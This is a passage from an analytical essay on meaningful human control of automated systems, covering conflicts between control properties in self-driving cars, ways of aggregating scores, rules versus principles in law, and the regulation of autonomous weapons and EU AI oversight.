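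Baum and colleagues reply that reasons come with roles. The research leader must protect unpublished work because she belongs to her institution, and must make time for students because she supervises them. A system that tracks these reasons tracks hers, not everybody's. Baum and colleagues accept that this works only where there is someone in such a role. In hiring, the employer delegates the task, so the specification contains the reasons that come with the employer's role. The applicants delegate nothing, so their reasons are included only if the employer's role includes duties towards them, as it plausibly does, or if somebody consults them when inspecting the results, as Baum and colleagues allow. Tying reasons to roles makes it clear who is responsible, but it also makes it easier to leave out the people whose exclusion worries Pozzi and Santoni de Sio.

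None of the four properties ensures that a human, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that weigh most on people. Software can keep to a well-made moral ODD, represent competence properly, leave managers free to overrule it, operate under a complete log of human decisions, and still reject an applicant whose interview no person has watched. Someone who believes that every applicant deserves a person's attention will say that the list misses the point of human control. Article 36 had insisted in 2013 that a human take a positive action to start each attack, but the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already lacked such a requirement. It can hold however many layers of software stand between a person and the effect, so it can cover an aircraft's collision avoidance system, where waiting for a human decision could be fatal.

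## Analysis of the properties: where they conflict with one another

Strengthening one of the four properties may weaken another, so improving one can fail to give people more meaningful human control over a system, even when everyone understands the task correctly. For example, if engineers make a car block more of its driver's dangerous commands, the car stays within its moral ODD more reliably, but the driver loses authority.

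Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect conflict inside a moral ODD, where a shorter journey may compete with safety, and they ask developers to include the people affected when writing it. But they present the properties themselves as supporting one another. Philosophers have closely analysed one conflict, between what a driver wants and what lawmakers want. Most of the other conflicts are inferences from the wording of the properties, not findings about working systems.

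### Blocking a command and keeping the right to give it

Flight envelope protection stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond safe limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest it as a general pattern for keeping AI systems within a moral ODD. In the same discussion, they insist that humans, not the AI, must decide whether and when a system should leave its moral ODD, but a pilot whose commands have no effect beyond the limit cannot make that decision.

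How serious the conflict is depends on whether the limits bind only the software or the driver as well. The heading of the property requires only that "the AI agent adheres to the boundaries of this domain", but the practical advice is to constrain the actions of the whole human-AI system, which includes the driver. If the limits bind only the software, the conflict disappears, because a driver who takes the wheel can do whatever she could do in an ordinary car, including racing past a school when the car's moral ODD excludes it. If the limits also bind the driver, she cannot race past the school, but she also cannot cross a solid line to let an ambulance through unless the developers allowed for that case.

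Suppose a checklist asks whether the system prevents operation outside its moral ODD and whether the driver can overrule the system at any time. A developer cannot truthfully answer yes to both questions about the same command. To answer yes to both, the developer would have to interpret one question loosely, for example by counting a warning as prevention.

Designers of military systems face a similar difficulty. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a tension between the claimed benefits of autonomy and people's reluctance to give up control, and proposes replacing the ideal of control with an ideal of command.

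Engineers who study automation often start from the principle that the human must have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, hold that whether this is correct depends on the context, and use probability theory to support letting the machine initiate a transfer of authority. Emergency braking is an easy case for them, since a driver may need longer to react than the situation allows. The ambulance is a harder case because the driver has time to react and knows something that the software may not represent.

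### The driver's reasons and the lawmaker's

Whether the driver should be able to overrule the car depends partly on whose reasons the car ought to follow. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) approach this question using the traffic psychologist John Michon's model of driving, in which drivers plan a trip, carry out manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operate the wheel and pedals. Philosophers of action similarly distinguish an intention that accompanies an act from a plan for the future. Some also count laws and social norms as reasons, because they coordinate people's plans.

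Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place all of these on one scale. A proximal reason is simple and close in time to the system's behaviour, like the intention to brake. A distal reason is more complex and further away in time, like the plan to get home or a traffic law, and it affects the behaviour through more proximal reasons. A reason's place on the scale depends only on its order relative to the others, so someone on Earth who intends to steer a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a proximal reason even though the vehicle takes about 14 minutes to respond. Drivers typically hold the proximal reasons and governments the distal ones, though drivers also have distal reasons, such as plans and values.

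The scale gives an unexpected reading of the 2016 crash, in which the car did not recognise a lorry. The car was responsive to the driver's proximal reasons, since he had chosen to let it drive and it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it was not responsive to his intention to arrive alive. It could not detect that he was in no position to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he failed to react to its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that better automation can mean more meaningful human control, even though the human does less.

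They then sketch how a highly automated car might choose among reasons, using two rules:

1. respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one;
2. respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

Two invented stories show the rules at work. Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives herself home through thick fog. She does not see a wrecked car in her lane, so her own car cuts the engine and swerves around it. Lucy intends to drive straight on, but she also intends to get home safely, and the car gives priority to the second, more distal intention. John comes to the same place with his autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to drive past. The steering wheel and pedals stop responding. The car pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help.

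Lucy would probably thank the engineers, since the car served her own plan, whereas John's car enforced a legal duty against both his intention and his plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not advocate cars like John's, and they say that other rules could favour individual freedom and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should follow.

The two rules have a flaw that a checklist could inherit. A more distal reason is not always more important. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves across a solid line. Her intention to swerve is proximal and the ban on crossing the line is distal, so the first rule blocks the swerve. A defender could reply that protecting life is the value behind the traffic law and is therefore even more distal. But as written, the rule still blocks the swerve, because the intention to swerve conflicts with at least one more distal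 reason. The engineers would have to add that a reason no longer counts once a more distal one defeats it. Even then, somebody could invoke freedom of movement, which is also a distal value, against almost any traffic law.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) simulates an everyday version of this conflict, in which a car comes up behind a slow cyclist and cannot overtake without breaking a lane rule. With an ordinary controller, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The researchers then added a layer that scores how well the car serves the people involved and makes it plan again if the scores fall. With this layer, the car followed the cyclist for 11 seconds, overtook, and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The driver waited less, but the scores dropped for a while as the car passed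 close to the cyclist, and the policymaker's score dropped further because it broke the lane rule. A car that followed Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules would have stayed behind the cyclist.

*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports experts' views on a scene of this kind. Most did not favour waiting. Only one said the car should follow the cyclist, and that expert was also the only one with a background in automated vehicle law. Several expected the driver to take over and overtake manually. If drivers do that, they break the rule themselves, and the car's record shows no violation.

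### Ability, authority and responsibility

John could not have kept driving, so he is not responsible for the stop. This follows from the rule that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues took from Flemisch and his colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

The symbols suggest numbers, but skill, permission and blame have no common unit. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also put the rule in terms of tasks, which is clearer. People should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. If R is the set of tasks that somebody answers for, A the set that she may perform and B the set that she can perform, the rule is

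R ⊆ A ⊆ B

A driver may be able to take over on a motorway with ten seconds' notice but not with one. Taking over with one second's notice is then not in B, and a manual that makes her responsible for it breaks the rule.

Engineers sometimes knowingly give people authority that they lack the ability to use well. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, they designed a car to take control in an emergency that left the driver no time to react. The driver kept the authority to take control back, but could not use it well at that moment. The designers accepted this mismatch because the law at the time required that a driver could always override the automation.

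Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state the rule correctly in their main discussion of this property, but in the practical advice that follows they write that "authority should not be smaller than ability". A reviewer who copied that sentence into a checklist would be applying a different rule. A drowsy driver with full authority over the car would pass, because her authority exceeds her ability. A skilled test driver would fail if the car limited her commands, and her employer could meet the requirement by removing the limits or by letting her skills decline.

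The reversed wording would be worse still for AI, to which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also apply the idea of ability and authority. Every new capability would have to come with permission to use it, so a car that became able to overtake would have to be allowed to, even if nobody thought that wise. If a reviewer enforced both versions, authority would have to equal ability exactly, and any training that gave someone a new ability would put the organisation out of compliance until that person's permissions changed.

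The sentence is almost certainly a slip, since the advice after it fits the correct version. It may read naturally because it resembles something people believe. People who are good at a job usually want the authority to do it, and withholding it is wasteful. But the rule is meant to keep people from taking the blame for things they could not control, not to prevent waste.

The correct rule also has a gap, because it sets an upper limit on each person's responsibility but no lower limit. The driver, the engineers and the manufacturer would all satisfy it if none of them had any responsibility. An organisation can therefore meet the rule by shrinking everybody's role until nobody is responsible for the car, and only tracing prevents this.

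### Links to everyone and responsibility in proportion

To support tracing, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask developers to log all relevant human decisions. After a crash, such a log might show that an engineer chose the training data, a manager approved the release, a road authority put off repainting the lane markings, and the driver missed two warnings. The log links each of them to the crash but does not record how much control each one had.

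People reading the log are likely to hold the driver responsible, because her entry is the last before the crash and the easiest to understand. After the 2016 crash, the manufacturer argued that the driver had received several warnings and was not properly monitoring the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that he may have had no training for this way of driving, and that the name "Autopilot" may have misled him. They also describe manufacturers who know the limits of their product and use terms and conditions to shift responsibility to drivers. A detailed record of warnings makes it easier to shift responsibility in this way.

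*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and change software, describes the same mistake in another industry. Responsibility falls on whoever was closest to the failure, even if that person could not halt the action or had no time to intervene. It suggests either giving that person the missing authority, access, tools and time, or moving the responsibility to someone who already has them. Both involve changing the organisation, which a better log does not do.

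The opposite can also happen. If forty people each made one small decision, each had little control over the result, and the rule allows each only a little responsibility. There may then be no one who can properly answer for a death. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". They mention research that uses information theory to quantify how far a human caused an outcome, but note that it relies on simplifying assumptions. Such a measure might help divide responsibility, but someone can contribute a great deal to an outcome without understanding it.

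The log conflicts with the rule about ability and authority when a reviewer treats a complete log as proof that responsibility is in the right place, though Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not present this as a conflict. A manufacturer could avoid it by giving one person the power and the information to stop a release, so that at least one person named in the log has real control.

### Explanations and the time to use them

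The property of compatible representations is a reason to tell the driver more. Suppose the car hands over control and its display says that the lane markings are poor and that it has detected a small pedestrian whose direction is uncertain. Reading this gives the driver the software's picture of the road, but it takes time. At 100 kilometres per hour a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who reads for three seconds travels more than 80 metres before she acts. If the display only told her to take over, she would react sooner but know less about what to do.

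Explanation therefore uses up time that the driver needs to be able to act. This conflict is an inference from combining the two properties. It does not arise for every piece of information, because a good display can save time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend ecological interface design, which presents complex data in an easily understood form. Up to some point, better information improves both understanding and reaction. After that, each further item takes time, and finding that point requires testing drivers.

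A driver's attention over a whole journey is also limited, but her picture of the road stays compatible with the car's only if she keeps watching. Participants in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, listed the need for continuous vigilance among the things that counted against sufficient control.

Suryana (2026) goes further in a proposition accompanying *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft, claiming that the only way to keep a human operator feeling responsible during automated driving is to make sure she continuously perceives the situation as potentially hazardous. Doctoral candidates at Delft offer such propositions for others to oppose, and "the only way" is a strong claim. But if it is even roughly right,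 the awareness of responsibility that the fourth property requires would leave the driver always feeling in danger, with little of the comfort she bought the automation for. She may also tire, which would lower her ability.

### Adapting to reasons and staying understandable

Reasons change, so a system that tracks them has to change too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want both people and AI to update their representations. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, expects drivers to gain control through training and experience, and assumes that a vehicle using AI will keep learning to follow human reasons better. But tracing requires somebody to understand what the system can do, and any update can make that understanding out of date.

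A car might learn from many trips that cyclists in one town want more room, and start to wait longer behind them. It would then respond better to the cyclists' reasons, but its driver would still expect it to overtake when it used to. She may grab the wheel because she thinks the car hasn't noticed its chance, or she may get used to its caution and stop watching. The engineers understand how the car learns but may not know that it has picked up this habit. If they froze the software, everyone's understanding would stay correct, but the cyclists would get less room than they want.

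Drivers adapt too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention that people may speed when the car helps them steer, so even a car that doesn't change can end up in situations its designers did not expect.

Tracking is also easier to measure than tracing. In simulator experiments, Suryana found that recorded behaviour captured some aspects of tracking but was not enough to infer tracing. A manufacturer that judged updates by driving data could therefore see tracking improve and miss the driver's growing confusion.

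Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not say that learning brings tracking into conflict with tracing. Baum and colleagues offer a partial solution to this conflict in their account of AI agents. A manager can correct a human assistant's misunderstanding by talking to them, but nobody can rely on conversation to correct an AI agent's underlying dispositions. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to inspect what the agent did and then revise a written specification, so somebody knows what changed and why. This is slower than letting the system learn by itself. They also distinguish training an agent to respond to reasons from containing it with limits that hold whatever it has learned. For example, a car could adapt its distance from cyclists within fixed limits that its driver knows. She would then understand the limits, even if she did not understand everything the car did within them.

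### Turning four scores into one

If the properties conflict, a reviewer needs a way to decide whether a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. An overall score seems to provide this, but it always depends on a rule for combining its parts. Calvert describes a cascade model that produces such a score for automated driving.

Suppose a car scores 0.9 for its moral ODD, 0.9 for compatible representations, 0.2 for ability and authority, and 0.9 for explicit links. The average is 0.725 and the minimum is 0.2, so with a pass mark of 0.7 the car passes if we use the average but fails badly if we use the minimum. The figures are invented, but it is easy to imagine a car with this pattern of scores if its documents are excellent and its driver gets only one second's warning.

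Averaging lets strengths compensate for weaknesses at a fixed rate, so better logging can make up for a driver who cannot intervene. This contradicts Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' view that a system completely lacking one property is not under meaningful human control. A car with perfect scores on three properties and zero for ability and authority averages 0.75, which is higher than the first car's average.

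Taking the minimum fits their view, because a zero on any property gives an overall score of zero. It assumes that a system is only as good as its weakest property and that 0.2 on one property is as bad as 0.2 on another. But a car that scored 0.2 on all four would get the same result as the first car. The minimum also stays the same when engineers improve any property except the weakest, whereas Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that every improvement helps. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, fits both claims better. It is zero if any score is zero and otherwise rises with each improvement. For the first car it is about 0.62. But it still lets a strong property make up for a weak one, and nobody has shown that control combines in this way.

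A reviewer can also set a threshold for each property and reject any system that falls below one. This assumes that someone can justify each threshold, and that a system just above it differs importantly from one just below it. The method suits a checklist because each threshold gives a yes or a no, and it shows which property failed. But thresholds cause problems when properties conflict.

In a hypothetical example, the same car has three designs. One blocks every command outside the moral ODD, one lets the driver overrule the car freely, and one lets her overrule it after a short delay.

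| Design | Keeping to the moral ODD | Driver's authority to overrule | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full block | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Free override | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| Delayed override | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

The free and delayed overrides have the same average score, but the delayed override has the higher minimum. With thresholds of 0.6, only the delayed override passes, and with thresholds of 0.7, no design does. If no other designs are available, the reviewer must then either keep the car off the road, which may be right, or lower a threshold. If the reviewer lowers a threshold until a design passes, it reflects what engineers can build rather than how much control is enough.

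The average also depends on the size of the steps between scores, which reviewers can seldom justify. Suppose a stricter reviewer squares each of these scores. The designs keep the same order on each property, but the averages become 0.485 for the free override and 0.425 for the delayed one, so the two no longer tie. The delayed override still has the higher minimum score.

The same choice arises inside the car, where engineers must combine the reasons of a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker. Suryana's method for scoring possible paths around a cyclist includes a function for the balance between these people and a step that aggregates their reasons. Whatever function engineers choose, they are deciding how much a cyclist's safety margin may shrink to save a driver's time.

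### Priorities, deliberation and redesign

One reply to these conflicts is that priorities should depend on the situation. The driver might have the last word by default, the car might take over when she has no time to react, and the limits might bind both of them near a school. Baum and colleagues allow for this, since in their account a specification can rank conflicting purposes, and each consideration holds by default until another defeats it. For example, a research leader will sooner or later have a student who urgently needs her time on the day of a funder's deadline, so the specification for her AI assistant should anticipate such cases.

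Priorities like these are more sensible than a single ranking, but either the driver or the software has to recognise which situation applies. In an emergency the software has to do it, because the driver has no time. If she is supposed to have priority in unfamiliar situations, the software must recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, and those are the situations where it is most likely to be wrong.

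Deliberation is another reply. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues rely on it when they say that judging whether a system keeps to its moral ODD takes a deliberated analysis of the people and circumstances involved. Nobody can deliberate in the second before a crash, but people can do so while they design the car and again after something has gone wrong. The result is usually a priority that the car then applies without further deliberation. Deliberation still has value because it makes somebody take responsibility for the choice. Baum and colleagues point out that a person may not realise she has made a choice until she sees what the system did. Similarly, a manufacturer might learn only from its trip records that its cars prioritised drivers' time over cyclists' space.

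Deliberation will not always produce agreement. Baum and colleagues, following the philosopher John Rawls, accept that careful people reasoning in good faith may weigh the same considerations differently, so they want specifications to stay open to challenge. A checklist could support this if it also asked the developer which properties took priority over others, who decided, and why. Evaluating those answers would require judgement, so the checklist would no longer consist only of yes-or-no items.

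The most satisfying response is to redesign the system to remove the conflict. With a separate lane for cyclists, the car need not choose between breaking a rule and making its driver wait. Lower speeds make it easier to give the driver explanations, because a car at 30 kilometres per hour travels 25 metres during three seconds of reading. In this case a narrower moral ODD increases the driver's ability, so one property strengthens another. A car that slows and stops safely when its driver does not respond, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted, no longer depends on her acting at the last moment.

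Engineers can also let the driver and the car steer together instead of handing control back and forth. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider this shared control promising, and participants in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reported a greater sense of control with it.

Each of these changes has a drawback. Lanes take money and space, lower speeds lengthen journeys, and a driver who shares the steering cannot rest. Some conflicts have no technical solution because they are between people. For example, John wants to go home, but the people in the wrecked car may need him to stop.

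## Legal texts: fixed rules or general principles for human control

When two properties of MHC conflict, somebody has to decide which takes priority, and for weapons, cars and hiring software that is often a lawmaker. The lawmaker must also choose how much to decide in advance. A rule specifies what people must do, such as "two people must confirm every match", while a principle states an aim, such as "people must be able to oversee the system effectively", and leaves its application to judgement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains versions of both requirements.

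A checklist works like a set of rules, so an old debate among legal scholars over rules and principles bears on whether a checklist can preserve MHC. Many of these scholars call principles "standards".

### Cost, certainty and drift

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, an American scholar of law and economics, distinguishes rules from principles by timing. He argues that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a court or regulator gives a principle much of its content afterwards. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour has already decided what is too fast, but if it bans "excessive" speed, a judge decides that after the drive.

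Rules are expensive to write because someone has to research the question first. Principles are cheaper to write, but every driver must then guess what a judge would think, and every judge must work out the answer. In simplified form, let W be the cost of writing the law, c the cost of applying it once, and n the number of times people apply it. A rule costs less overall than a principle when

W(rule) + n × c(rule) < W(principle) + n × c(principle)

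or, since applying a rule is cheaper,

n > (W(rule) − W(principle)) / (c(principle) − c(rule))

If a rule cost 2 million euros to write and 100 euros in legal advice per decision, and a principle cost 200,000 euros to write and 1,000 euros in advice per decision, the rule would be cheaper overall after more than 2,000 decisions. On this reasoning, hiring software suits a rule, because employers make the same kind of decision many thousands of times. Attacks in war differ so much that rule-writers could not research most of them beforehand.

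People often call rules crude because they catch harmless acts and miss harmful ones. Kaplow replies that this compares a simple rule with a principle that a judge applies in all its complexity. A rule can be complex too. For example, a speed limit could vary with the weather and the road. Some complaints about checklists for MHC are likewise complaints about short checklists. But if Dancy is right that any further circumstance can change how a reason counts, a longer checklist would reduce the problem but not remove it.

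In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argues that rules give more certainty than principles when the activity is simple and stable and little money depends on it. He expects principles to give more certainty when the activity is complex and changing and the economic interests are large, which challenges the usual argument for rules. People with good lawyers search detailed rules for gaps, as they do in tax law, and each rule added to close a gap gives the lawyers new wording to work around.

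Some of Braithwaite's evidence comes from nursing homes. American inspectors worked with more than 500 federal requirements, while Australian inspectors worked with 31 broad ones, such as whether a home gave its residents a homelike environment. Braithwaite and his colleagues found high agreement among the Australian inspectors. No American inspector could attend to hundreds of items, so different inspectors concentrated on different ones. The two countries' systems also differed in other ways, so the number of requirements may not explain the whole difference. But the comparison undermines the assumption that adding items makes a review more predictable.

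Principles also change once regulators begin to use them, as Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, describes in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). The UK's financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, asked firms to follow broad principles such as treating customers fairly. Firms want to know what will satisfy a regulator, so they ask for guidance and then treat it as binding. A principle can thus become a set of rules that no legislature has adopted. Heavy enforcement speeds up this change because frightened firms look for a safe way to comply, but without enforcement firms can ignore the principle. In 2009, after the banking crisis, the authority's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

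### If-then rules for weapons

The three roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini give humans, as failsafe, accountable agent and moral decision-maker, amount to principles, and the two propose to get from them to rules by way of if-then statements. As Calvert summarises the method, the "if" part describes what mission a weapon has, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks. The "then" part names the form of human control that those conditions call for. The forms come from a scale of five levels that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

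1. a person deliberates about the target before every attack;
2. a program lists targets and a person chooses among them;
3. the program selects a target and a person must approve it;
4. the program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it;
5. the program selects and attacks without a person.

Under such a rule, level 4 might be enough for a ship's defences if the mission is to stop missiles aimed at the ship (what), the ship is on open sea that the crew has confirmed to be clear of civilian traffic (where), and the system uses a fixed profile of speed and heading that the software cannot change by learning (how). A trained operator would have to watch and be able to veto. If the ship enters a harbour, the "where" condition fails and the permission lapses.

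Amoroso and Tamburrini require the stricter levels of control for every weapon by default, because it is uncertain how autonomous weapons will behave. They would allow a lower level only in cases that states have listed in an international agreement, on the shared conviction that it still lets humans play all three roles. The default also makes their list much harder to evade than an ordinary list of prohibitions, since a new kind of weapon that the drafters failed to foresee would be subject to the stricter levels instead of being permitted.

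The rule for the ship still needs judgement. Somebody has to decide whether the sea is clear, and "limited time" could mean thirty seconds or three. An operator with three seconds to veto an attack is in much the same position as Article 36's person at the fire button. Calvert also lists three policies from the two authors' earlier work. In boxed autonomy, a person confines the weapon to a set operational area. In denied autonomy, a human failsafe controls every critical event. In supervised autonomy, people monitor the weapon throughout and intervene when necessary. The rule for the ship combines boxed and supervised autonomy, but if the operator has too little time to use the veto, only boxed autonomy remains.

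Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, prefers to leave the meaning of MHC partly vague. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she describes how states could interpret it differently. One might require a person to approve each of a weapon's actions, another only the ability to veto them, and another might consider the original programming sufficient. She sees benefits in this imprecision when the technology is new and the law needs wide agreement. But she argues that existing humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, should set a floor. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, and no one should interpret MHC in a way that conflicts with these duties or weakens them.

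Crootof's floor rules out the claim that programming alone provides enough human control if the resulting attacks are indiscriminate. It would also count against a demand for human approval if the delay led to more civilian deaths. But the floor consists of principles, and Article 36 thought that one of them, proportionality, could not be reduced to software tests. So Crootof's proposal limits what states may claim but doesn't specify what an engineer should build.

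### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons, as quoted in *Meaningful Human Command*, by whether a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Their design must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2018, the United States told the UN expert group that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context.

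Judgement over the use of force is also a weaker requirement than control over a weapon. A commander who launches a weapon to search an area for radar stations has exercised judgement about using force, even if she cannot call the weapon back.

The directive surrounds this open phrase with fixed procedures. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off and an interface they can readily understand. Senior officials must approve some weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Certain systems are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary may waive it when the military need is urgent.

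The directive therefore specifies who must decide and when, but not what they should decide. An official who signs the approval has followed the procedure, whether she questioned the developers for a week or skimmed their summary. The reviews are internal to the department, so outsiders can seldom tell whether officials ever refuse approval.

### What the UN expert group agreed

For three years the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked through drafts by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. In its final report of September 2026, the group describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

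This was meant to be a fixed starting point, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, questions how much it settles. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. They would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair said the new wording meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a network of sensors and weapons, different parts may find, confirm and strike the target each time. People could then not always say beforehand which parts make up the weapon. A reviewer using a checklist would have the same problem, because she has to know which system she is reviewing before she can start.

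The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a September meeting, records the chair as saying that the agreed elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. The wording had changed several times. Drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from a disarmament group, records that in 2025 the chair asked whether this allowed indirect control, exercised before the weapon selects its target. Greece told the September meeting that it preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

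The final week of talks shows how negotiators choose between rules and principles when every state has a veto. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains why he deleted a paragraph. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have, so he left the paragraph to possible future negotiations. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Under a draft from the previous December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

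He also softened a paragraph on understanding. He said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new text would ensure only that something "can be understood". The new wording comes close to the tracing condition, but an engineer at the factory may be able to understand a weapon that the commander in the field cannot.

Human Rights Watch adds that the final report no longer refers to the design and development of weapons or to ethical considerations. According to the chair, measures to reduce risk still cover various stages of a weapon's life cycle. But the deletion is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the four properties, because designers would have to build them in.

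Governments disagree about how much the rules should specify. Russia told the September meeting that states should choose the specific forms and methods of control. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for "robust and clear rules" in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) and called users' functional understanding of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control.

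The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) would avoid some of the difficulty by restricting targets. Its working paper for the final session recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out targeting a school that soldiers are using as a barracks. An inspector could check a weapon's target profile against this rule far more easily than she could judge whether a commander had control. The rule would exclude many of the worst cases, but it could not replace control because it would not establish who is responsible when the weapon mistakes a lorry for a tank.

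The Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, did not resolve the dispute. At its midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch (2026) and its allies had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate one. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The Turkish channel A News reports that the expert group will recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, as did Israel, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

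The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". A News reports that the ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a call for negotiations by 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

Whether a text is binding does not determine how precise it is, since a treaty can bind states to a vague principle. But the convention works by consensus, which favours vague wording because governments can most easily agree on text that each can interpret in its own way. Crootof saw this ease of agreement as a benefit of imprecision. The consensus rule has also allowed a few military powers to keep the precise duties out.

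### Article 14 and the capacities of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, which include hiring software, though the EU has postponed these duties. It requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. That is a principle. A list of capacities follows, and the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

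- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The list overlaps with two of the four properties. Understanding and interpretation correspond to compatible representations, and the powers to override and stop correspond to authority. The list has no equivalent of tracking, since it doesn't require the system to respond to the right reasons. Under Article 14, human oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which gives the overseer something to watch for but leaves the moral judgements to her.

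The employer has duties of its own. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system (a "deployer") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. So the software company can supply a good manual and a working override while the employer gives each manager forty seconds per applicant, and each could claim to have done its part. The item on automation bias is especially easy to meet on paper, because a provider can put a warning about over-relying on scores in the manual, but a manager who has read it may still over-rely on them.

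Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, divide the people around an AI system by their causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process runs without her by default but she can prevent, change or override the result. They classify the oversight that Article 14 requires as on the loop. They add that being in the right position is typically necessary but not sufficient, because the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. These requirements are close to the rule about ability, authority and responsibility.

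The EU wrote a strict rule for one use, identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. An inspector can check that both names are on the form, but it is still hard to establish whether the second officer examined the picture or confirmed the match because the first one had.

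### Decisions "based solely" on a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. The preamble's examples of such decisions include online recruitment without any human intervention.

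Baum and Laux note that many people interpret "solely" as a demand for a human in the loop. They count anyone whose sign-off is mandatory as in the loop, "however routine" the sign-off is. An employer could therefore have a manager approve every rejection without reading it and argue that the decisions were not solely automated.

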